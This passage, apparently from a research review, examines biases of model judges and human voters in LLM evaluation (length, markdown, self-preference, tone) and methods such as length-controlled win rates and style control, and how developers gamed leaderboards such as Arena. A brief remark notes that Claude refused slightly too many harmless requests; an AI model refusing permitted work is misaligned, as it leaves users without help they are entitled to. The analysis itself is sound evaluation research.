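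The third step is the weak point because the strongest factor the judges share could be a preference for length. Suppose judge A's mark is quality plus length and judge B's is quality minus length, where quality and length vary equally and independently. Adding the marks cancels length and leaves quality. But if A's mark were length plus quality and B's were length minus quality, adding them would leave length. The marks would follow exactly the same pattern in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show whether their sum measures quality or length.

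*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026), a later paper by two of CARE's creators, proves a general version of this result and gets around it with an experiment. Shin and Sala change an answer's formatting, length or position while trying to keep its content the same, and have the same judges mark both versions. If the content is unchanged, any consistent change in the marks must come from the presentation. The method then reduces the part of the marks that responds to such changes and gives less weight to the judges that respond most. It uses 32 pairs for each kind of change, plus some human labels to choose the changes and settings.

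On Chatbot Arena votes, VoirDire was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the better version of CARE. On MT-Bench votes, it managed 62.4% and a plain average 61.3%, while both versions of CARE did worse than the average (59.4% and 58.1%). Shin and Sala also measured how far a panel's combined mark, on a scale of 1 to 10, moved when someone added rich formatting or references to an answer:

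| Method of combining | Change after adding formatting | Change after adding references |
|---|---|---|
| Most common mark | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Plain average | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CARE | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| VoirDire | 0.30 | 0.23 |

VoirDire removed about 40% of the formatting effect that remained after plain averaging. Some of the rest may be deserved, because the rewriting sometimes expanded the answers.

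### Which biases a mixed jury removes

A jury of different models should reduce any bias that varies between its members. The clearest example is a judge's bias towards models from its own family. If one judge in three scores those models a point too high, their average score rises by only a third of a point.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested majority voting with judges from five model families. On programming problems, voting significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five families. On an instruction-following test, most of the reductions were not significant. Some of the remaining self-preference came from wrong answers that several judges accepted.

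The remaining bias may have little effect on a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) compared rankings from a mixed panel with and without judges from the tested model's own company. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016. But the choice of judges can still matter a lot. In *Who Judges Matters*, replacing a panel balanced across model families with an unbalanced one changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Favouritism towards a judge's own family may not explain all of these changes, because a different panel also has different preferences.

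Differences in severity should shrink too. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined three different models, the average bias fell by 37.0% for ratings of sentiment and 34.6% for ratings of toxicity. If the biases were independent and centred on zero, the expected fall would be about 1 − 1/√3, or 42%, so most of this bias seems to have been particular to each model. Adding more than three judges helped little further. But a jury can't remove harshness that its members share, and most of Sunkavalli's essay judges were harsh.

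A jury should help least with formatting bias, because most of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown. The five style bias scores average +0.53, and the judges individually chose markdown in an average of 79% of the test pairs. A majority vote could make the preference stronger. If the judges voted independently at their measured rates, the majority would choose markdown in about 95% of pairs. Correlated votes would lower that figure, but not to the human rate of 57%.

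Trimming the highest and lowest of the five bias scores would not help either. It raises the average from +0.53 to +0.60, because the lowest score belongs to GPT-4o, the only judge close to neutral.

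## How are length and style taken out of a win rate?

If benchmark designers can measure a feature that most of the judges prefer, they can estimate how much it adds to a score and subtract that amount. Adding judges or discarding the most extreme marks doesn't remove a preference that most of the judges share.

AlpacaEval randomised the order of the answers from the start but did not correct for length, because people in its data also favoured longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues therefore added the length-controlled win rate.

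### The regression behind length control

The method starts with a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a win, which the software fits to the judge's existing verdicts. The log-odds that the tested model's answer beats the baseline's are the sum of three terms:

model + φ · tanh(*d*) + instruction.

The model term is the general gap in strength between the two models and is the same for every question. In the length term, *d* is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each extra paragraph adds less to the length term than the one before. The instruction term adjusts for some questions being harder for the baseline than others.

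To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability of a win for each of the 805 questions and averages the results.

Suppose a model has a 60% win rate on a typical question, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in log-odds. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the length coefficient φ is 0.6. Length then contributes 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.457. Without it, the log-odds are 0.405 − 0.457 = −0.052 and the win rate is 1/(1 + e^0.052) = 48.7%, which puts the model slightly behind the baseline. Doubling the length difference to two standard deviations would raise length's contribution only to 0.578.

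The software fits φ separately for each model, so it estimates φ by comparing the model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones. If the model wins more often on the questions where it wrote much more than the baseline, φ is positive. If all of a model's answers were longer than the baseline's by about the same large amount, its win rate would be hard to correct, because the effect of length would look the same as greater strength. The family term in Katoch and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness.

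Fitting each model separately also keeps a new entry from changing the other models' scores. The result still behaves like a win rate, so if model A has 30% against model B, then B has 70% against A. Dividing a win rate by the length of the answers would not preserve this symmetry.

### How well it works

Dubois and colleagues tested the control by telling six models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. If a benchmark measures content, its scores should not change much with such an instruction.

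| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
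| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

Before the control, one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Preview's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. With the control, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and Mixtral's was almost the same across prompts. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1. On a log-odds scale, which allows a fairer comparison between models with high and low win rates, the range narrowed by 78% for GPT-4 Preview and 42% for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real differences in quality, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

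The control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07).

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with a later Arena ranking that covered more models. The correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953, but it rose from 0.917 to 0.969 when they used a length-corrected version of the same human ranking. This makes sense if people favour length too, because a control that removes the judge's whole preference for length should match human votes best after the same preference has been removed from them.

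### Style control for human votes

The votes on Chatbot Arena come from people, so any correction there deals with human preferences, but the method is much the same. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site added four terms to its Bradley-Terry model, for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

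(strength of A − strength of B) + length + headers + bold + lists.

The style-controlled ranking orders models by the strengths that the software estimates alongside these terms. Each style coefficient is the same for all models, unlike AlpacaEval's φ.

The two methods also measure length differently. LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20/1,020, or 2%, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 33%. AlpacaEval would count both differences as 20 tokens.

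Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. A regression can estimate the combined effect of correlated features more reliably than their separate effects.

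Coefficients from one set of votes may not suit another. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected 795 human votes on ten models, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17), and headers had no effect. In August 2025, Arena, as the site is now called, returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default because style affected votes differently there (*Leaderboard Changelog*).

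Arena later extended the method to sentiment by counting emojis and having Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for a harsh tone with requests such as "Roast me". Controlling for tone would treat following those requests as mere style.

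How much a ranking changes depends on which features count as style. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 human votes from Compar:IA, the French government's equivalent of Chatbot Arena. Controlling for formatting alone barely changed the ratings, which had a correlation of 0.985 with the originals. Controlling for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Varied vocabulary was one of the strongest features, raising the odds of winning by 16.8% for each standard deviation. Readers may simply like varied wording, but it may also mean that an answer is more specific or covers more of the subject.

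Style terms also work with model judges. Arena-Hard-v2, the second version of Arena-Hard-Auto, has a length term, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used to compare training methods. This kind of correction takes little extra compute because it reuses the existing answers and verdicts.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to have the judge compare answers of similar length in the first place. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of AlpacaEval that does this, called AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the reference from the same band.

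Hu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-4 answers written under three different prompts. The "quality enhancement" prompt asked for relevance and logic as well as detail. Human voters compared the answers twice, once with AlpacaEval's usual baseline and once with references of similar length.

| Prompt | Human votes, usual baseline | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, similar length |
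|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, because the first two columns differ by up to 24 points. The comparison is unfair because the people in the first column voted on answers of different lengths, while length control estimates the result at equal lengths. The last column is a better standard, and measured against it the gaps shrink to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

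The remaining gaps suggest that the control goes too far. Compared with human votes at similar lengths, the controlled win rates were higher for the concise answers and lower for the two longer kinds. The gap was largest for answers whose prompt asked for better content as well as more of it. When the reference answers were of similar length, GPT-4's verdicts were within 1.2 points of the human votes for all three prompts.

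Matching has its own weakness. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or cutting a reference to a set length can change its quality. If a question needs 50 words, a 900-word reference is a poor answer, and an equally long answer from the tested model may beat it, even though a reader would have preferred a short answer that the judge never sees.

Researchers can avoid writing new references by keeping only existing pairs of similar length, but this discards most of the data. *reWordBench* (2025) kept pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs. With so few, the margin of error on a win rate is 6 to 10 percentage points, too wide to detect many of the gains that training studies report.

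A coarser method keeps all the pairs, calculates one win rate for answers longer than the baseline's and another for shorter ones, and averages the two. Dubois and colleagues found that this matched human votes slightly less well than their regression did (0.95 against 0.98). The average also becomes unstable when a model nearly always writes more than the baseline, because very few of its answers are then in the shorter group.

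### When length is part of the quality

The main objection to all these controls is that a longer answer may be better because it contains more. Suppose a judge ignores length and rewards correct reasons. One model gives three where the baseline gives one, at 40 words each. The longer answers win more often, so the regression attributes the wins to length and removes credit that the model earned with its reasons. This judge's verdicts could look exactly like those of a judge that rewards padding.

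Scores can rise with length even when the judge doesn't seem to favour length itself. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models mark answers to 24 exam questions, most of which came with an official answer. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher (correlations of 0.60 to 0.74). But writers whose answers were 2.3 times as long overall scored no higher. Lin concludes that longer answers to a question scored higher because they were more complete.

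Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, changed the lengths experimentally. Practising lawyers compared better and worse versions of legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the better versions were usually longer. The lawyers chose the better version 70.3% of the time. The researchers then regenerated the worse version so that it was the longer one, and the figure fell to 43.7%. If being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, with *q* for quality and *l* for length,

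q + l = 70.3 − 50 = 20.3 and q − l = 43.7 − 50 = −6.3,

so *l* is 13.3 points and *q* is 7.0. About 66% of the lawyers' original preference was therefore linked to length. The researchers warn that this need not be bias, because good legal work deals with exceptions and details, and those take space. The longer version of the worse answer may also have covered more of them.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that style control made the human rankings on Compar:IA agree better with tests of ability, as one might expect it to if it removed only bias. For 38 models, the correlation between the human ranking and an index of many capability tests was 0.717 before any control, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for everything they measured. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven of the tests or indices they used, although each drop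 was small enough to be chance. This is only modest evidence against style control, because a test of advanced mathematics doesn't measure everything people want from a chatbot.

Huang and colleagues state that such a correction assumes true quality doesn't depend on length on average. For cases where it does, they add a setting that removes only part of the length effect. In the earlier example, removing half of it would give a win rate of 54.4%, between the raw 60% and the fully controlled 48.7%. The verdicts alone aren't enough to determine which of the three win rates is fairest.

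Dubois and colleagues defend their figure as an estimate of what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long, and they list the wish to make that comparison as a simplifying assumption. A length-controlled win rate of 48.7% is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical set of answers, and it doesn't imply that the 11.3 points removed by the adjustment were undeserved.

This is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish what the hypothetical answers would contain. Cutting an answer to the baseline's length could improve it if it was padded, but would remove facts if it was dense. The regression uses one φ for all of a model's answers, so it can't distinguish padded answers from dense ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

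A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the presentation but not the content, as Shin and Sala tried to do with formatting. Length is harder to test this way because extra words usually add information. Until such evidence exists, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

### Why order is easier to correct for

This objection would not apply to a music contest that draws lots for the running order. The contest could subtract the average advantage of a late slot without taking away anything a pianist had earned, unless the later pianists try harder.

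Developers influence the length of their models' answers through training and prompts, and a better model may write more because it has more to say. Since length isn't assigned at random, correcting for it is like estimating how a gymnast would have scored with an easier routine.

Arena made a correction of the simpler kind in May 2026. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias. A developer can't choose which side its model appears on or which chats it joins, so neither advantage reflects a better answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a human-vote ranking that also corrects for loading time. Loading time isn't assigned at random, but it adds nothing to the text,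 so correcting for it can't remove credit for good content.

Developers can also exploit the correction, because they control the length of their models' answers. They can cut a model's weak answers to a few characters and leave the strong ones at full length. The short answers lose, the regression attributes those losses to length, and the estimated win rate at equal length becomes far too high. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%. Length control without a safeguard raised it to 25.9%, and adding a penalty on large values of φ brought it down to 12.2%. The penalty makes the regression attribute losses to the model first and to length only afterwards, and it barely changes the scores of models that don't use the trick.

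## Which wins of preference-tuned models survive correction?

Preference tuning tends to make a model's answers longer, so correcting for length should reduce its win. How much of the win remains varies a lot.

The first four rows of the table below come from the AlpacaEval leaderboard of 19 March 2024, which Dubois and colleagues published with and without length control. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The Llama 3 rows come from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), and the Tülu 3 rows come from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). Both papers give only length-controlled win rates in their main results. SimPO and LD-DPO are variants of DPO designed to limit response length.

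The last four rows are ranks from human votes on Chatbot Arena, as reported by LMSYS and by The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). An arrow separates the scores before and after preference tuning.

| Model | Date | Judge | Correction | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | March 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | 34.9% | 30.0% |
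| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | March 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | March 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| TÜLU 2 7B, DPO | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | References of similar length | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| TÜLU 2 13B, DPO | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | References of similar length | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
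| TÜLU 2 70B, DPO | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | References of similar length | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | – | 38.3% → 40.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | – | 38.3% → 39.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, LD-DPO | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | – | 38.3% → 44.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO on pairs chosen by GPT-4o | 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | – | 12.2% → 32.8% |
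| Tülu 3 8B, DPO on pairs from small models | 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | – | 12.2% → 36.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B, SimPO on pairs from small models | 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | Length regression | – | 12.2% → 28.4% |
| Grok-2-mini | August 2024 | Human votes | Length and formatting | 6th | 18th |
| GPT-4o-mini | August 2024 | Human votes | Length and formatting | 6th | 11th |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2024 | Human votes | Length and formatting | 16th | 10th |
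| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental version | April 2025 | Human votes | Length and formatting | 2nd | 5th |

### From second place to tenth

Before length control, the three open models at the top of the table ranked second, third and fourth on AlpacaEval, behind the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. With length control, they ranked tenth, eleventh and twelfth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from seventh to second.

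Snorkel's model fell in the ranking mostly because other models gained. Its 4.9-point loss alone would have left it no lower than sixth. Length control also raises the scores of models that write less than the baseline, whose answers averaged 2,049 characters. Snorkel's model averaged 2,616 characters and Opus 1,388. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged only 1,140, and its win rate nearly doubled, from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's model led it by 19.1 points before the correction and trailed it by 0.2 points afterwards.

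Dubois and colleagues found the biggest falls in rank among open models trained on preferences. They consider this consistent with developers exploiting the judge's bias towards length. But training on preferences that favour long answers would have the same effect, even if the developers didn't intend it.

Correction can shrink a win without eliminating it. Measuring what tuning contributed requires testing the same model before and after tuning, but Snorkel's 30.0% compares the tuned model with GPT-4 Turbo. If the untuned model would have won 15% at equal length, tuning doubled its win rate, but if it would have won 30%, tuning only added length. Snorkel also submitted the best of 16 answers to each question, so some of the score may come from that selection.

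### TÜLU 2 with references of similar length

Hu and colleagues compared models of three sizes before and after DPO. DPO lengthened the answers by 39% to 45%, and the win rate against AlpacaEval's usual baseline more than doubled at every size. The gain shrank but did not disappear when they compared each answer with a GPT-4 reference of similar length.

| Size | Average answer | Gain, usual baseline | Gain, similar length | Odds of winning, usual baseline | Odds of winning, similar length |
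|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 words | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | × 2.4 | × 1.6 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 words | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | × 2.7 | × 1.7 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 words | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | × 2.3 | × 1.8 |

In percentage points, 68% to 84% of the gain survives. This understates the loss, because the untuned models start from a higher win rate when the references are of similar length. A rise from 3.6% to 8.3% is a larger relative improvement than one from 5.8% to 9.0%. The odds in the last two columns account for this, and on the log-odds scale only 53% to 67% of the gain survives.

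Even the smallest surviving gain, 3.2 points, is about 2.4 standard errors on 805 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, the tuned and untuned models were not compared with the same references. The untuned models' answers averaged close to 200 words, the boundary between the two shortest groups of references. After DPO, more of their answers would have been compared with references of 200 to 400 words. The test understates DPO's gains if those references are harder to beat than the shortest ones, and overstates them if they are easier. GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the comparisons, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

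### A gain with shorter answers

A win is more convincing when the tuned model writes shorter answers than it did before tuning, because a judge's preference for long answers would then count against it. Liu and colleagues obtained such wins by changing how DPO treats long answers.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the answer gets longer. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes DPO sensitive to length. Their derivation shows that a small change in the probability of the less likely answer affects the training objective more than the same change in the other answer's probability. When the preferred answer is longer, training therefore mainly raises its probability. When the rejected answer is longer, training mainly lowers that answer's probability, which need not make the short answer more likely.

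This argument is weaker than it looks because DPO's margin uses logarithms of probabilities, and an equal change in either logarithm has an equal effect on the objective. But Liu and colleagues also observed that DPO lengthened the answers of all six models they tested on AlpacaEval.

LD-DPO reduces the weight of the extra tokens in the longer answer. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the method multiplies the log-probabilities of the preferred answer's last 100 tokens by a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it is ordinary DPO, and at α = 0 it ignores those tokens.

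| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | LD-DPO | Tokens per answer: before, DPO, LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 6.6% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 10.4% | 220, 266, 208 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 23.5% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 28.2% | 452, 487, 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 8.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% | 16.8% | 167, 235, 144 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 40.2% | 39.1% | 44.0% | 326, 393, 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 7.6% | 10.2% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 173, 204, 155 |
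| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 34.1% | 35.6% | 35.1% | 40.9% | 373, 437, 356 |

All the win rates are length-controlled. Ordinary DPO raised every one, but by a rough calculation only the 4.2-point gain for the fine-tuned Llama 3 exceeds two standard errors. All of LD-DPO's gains do, and its answers were shorter on average than the untuned model's in all six cases, so the judge's bias toward longer answers can't easily explain those gains.

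Selection may have inflated these wins, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α and reported the best result for each model, but used fixed settings for the other methods. The ratings in the preference data, UltraFeedback, also came from GPT-4, which is closely related to the judge. In their leakage test, Li, Sun and colleagues found that this kind of overlap had a small effect when the teacher model only chose between answers, but they tested just one small model.

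On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 24.3% before tuning, 27.6% after DPO and 28.0% after LD-DPO. These win rates are not corrected for length, so a judge's preference for longer answers could have raised them. LD-DPO's answers averaged 485 tokens, compared with 560 for DPO, which suggests that the extra length did little or nothing to raise DPO's score on this benchmark.

### Training without a judge's labels

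Most of the gains in Liu and colleagues' table are a few points. The largest corrected gain in the opening table is much bigger, and its training data was made without a model judge. Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The standard recipe for tuning it takes answers from strong models and uses GPT-4o's scores to decide which to prefer. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.2% to 32.8%.

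Geng and colleagues replaced all of this with a simple rule, marking an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and an answer to the same question from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. The Qwen models' own win rates were only 17.8% and 7.2%, but the model trained on their answers reached 36.1%. The preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), partly because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit.

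Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. It agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them, yet the model trained on its labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and had a lower length-controlled win rate. They think GPT-4o's preference for longer answers probably caused this. If they are right, a judge's length bias can pass into a model through the labels, and the length correction then lowers that model's score.

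The starting model matters too. When Geng and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been preference-tuned, its win rate rose only from 24.9% to 26.3%. The preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama, so better data might have helped more.

### Two bold headings become eighty

Correcting for length with regression does not remove any advantage that comes from formatting when answers are equally long. This advantage could be large, because preference tuning can greatly exaggerate a small difference in style.

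Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama 3.2 3B, which normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. The model then averaged 81.1 headings, with nearly every word starting a new section. Supervised fine-tuning on the same three-heading answers instead lowered the original average to 4.4.

| Training | Headings per answer |
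|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model to copy the number of headings in them, while DPO only pushes it to use more or fewer. If the judge labeling the training pairs slightly prefers bold text, the trained model could therefore use far more of it than any answer the judge saw. In real preference data, many other differences between answers also affect which one is preferred, so the effect should usually be weaker.

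The length-controlled wins in the table have not passed this test. Unlike Arena's style control, AlpacaEval's regression has no term for formatting. That omission could matter, since most of Soumik's judges preferred markdown.

### When two corrections disagree

Whether a win survives can depend on the choice of correction. The "quality enhancement" prompt from Hu and colleagues raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 70.2% without any training.

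| Measure | Win rate | Gain over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.2% | +20.2 |
| Length regression | 49.4% | −0.6 |
| References of similar length | 57.8% | +7.8 |
| Human votes, references of similar length | 58.9% | +8.9 |

The regression attributes the whole win to length, but well over a third of it survives in the comparison with similar references, and people agreed with that comparison. Correcting by regression could therefore take away a deserved win from a tuned model that improves in the same way.

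The same prompt raised the uncorrected win rate of Llama 3 70B from 34.3% to 56.5%. This gain of 22.2 points is larger than the 8.3 points from DPO on the largest TÜLU 2 model, although Llama's higher starting point makes a given gain in points easier. Researchers who compare models before and after tuning should give both versions a good prompt. Otherwise, they may credit tuning with an improvement that one paragraph of instructions could have produced.

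### Who fell and who rose on Arena

The ranks on Chatbot Arena come from human votes, so they show which models depended on style to win people over, but not whether a model judge was biased.

When LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, Grok-2-mini fell furthest among the 20 models in its overall table, from 6th to 18th. An older version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 11th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell further, from 4th to 11th, and Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Several models start in 6th place because models can share a rank.

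LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model is sixth in LMSYS's overall table both before and after correction. It rose only on the hard prompts, from fourth to third.

Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini to 8th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 11th, the same as controlling for both. This fits Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, which describes the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks and also notes that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control has no term for refusals, so a model that wins because its opponent declined to answer still gets credit for the win. That seems fair if the request was harmless, but less fair if the opponent was right to refuse.

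None of these results compares a model with its own untuned version. They show that style influenced how finished models ranked, so they are weaker evidence about preference tuning than the TÜLU 2 results.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, Arena ranked two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, reproduced by Willison in *llama 4*, gave an Arena score of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version. That version ranked second. According to The Decoder, Arena then added the version Meta had released for download, which ranked 32nd a few days later.

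In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so its lead over the released version doesn't seem to come mainly from length and markdown. Some of the lead probably came from tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that the experimental version fell in the ranking and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose when Arena added terms for sentiment and emojis. The experimental version may also have given better answers.

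The gap is hard to measure from ranks because many models on the board had nearly equal scores, so a modest difference in score could cover many places. Also, the fifth place is a corrected rank, while the 32nd appears to be uncorrected.

The win largely survived style correction, but it belonged to a different model from the one people could download, a more serious problem that no style correction can fix. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

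Meta also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on Arena in one month before the release. Arena did not require developers to publish every score. If all 27 models were equally good and each score had a standard error of five points, the highest score would typically be about ten points too high by luck alone, and style control would not correct that error.

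Private testing also gives developers data on what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from the same site. They call this overfitting to Arena. The models could also have really improved on the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, and then the mistake would be to treat that improvement as general ability. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

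### Sorting the wins

The results fall into four groups, plus one test that hardly any of them has faced.

| Outcome | Wins |
|---|---|
| Survive a length correction | LD-DPO on six models, with shorter answers than before tuning; DPO and SimPO on Tülu 3 8B |
| Survive but shrink | DPO on TÜLU 2 at all three sizes; the experimental Llama 4's high rank (human votes) |
| Reverse | Snorkel's lead over Claude 3 Opus and the June 2023 GPT-4; Grok-2-mini's lead over Claude 3 Opus (human votes) |
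| Too small to call | DPO on five of Liu and colleagues' six models |
| Not tested with judges from another family, or with a joint correction | All the before-and-after wins in the opening table |

All the reversals are between models from different developers. In the before-and-after comparisons, length correction reduced gains but never turned one into a loss. Frequent reversals there would be surprising, because tuning would have to make the content worse while making the answers longer.

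Changing the judge can do more to undo these wins. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the DPO model beat the fine-tuned one on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but lost to it on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The questions also differed, so the judge may not be the only cause. GPT-4.1 and the usual judge on the other two benchmarks are both OpenAI models, and a judge from another company could disagree more.

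Dubois and colleagues tried judges from other companies on five models. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the models in the same order, which is reassuring for large differences, but the gaps varied a lot with the judge. Mistral Large led the June 2023 GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 7.7 when Claude was, and 11.2 when it judged itself. Many preference-tuning gains are smaller than that variation. The five models included none of the open models that fell in the ranking, and no model was tested both before and after preference tuning.

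Katoch and colleagues' joint correction for position, length and family also doesn't isolate what tuning contributed, because it covers finished models on MT-Bench. A stronger test would compare a model's answers before and after tuning, using judges from at least two unrelated families and showing them the answers in both orders, and would estimate the effects of length and formatting together. One judge can score a model on Arena-Hard for roughly $20, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

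### How much rests on old models

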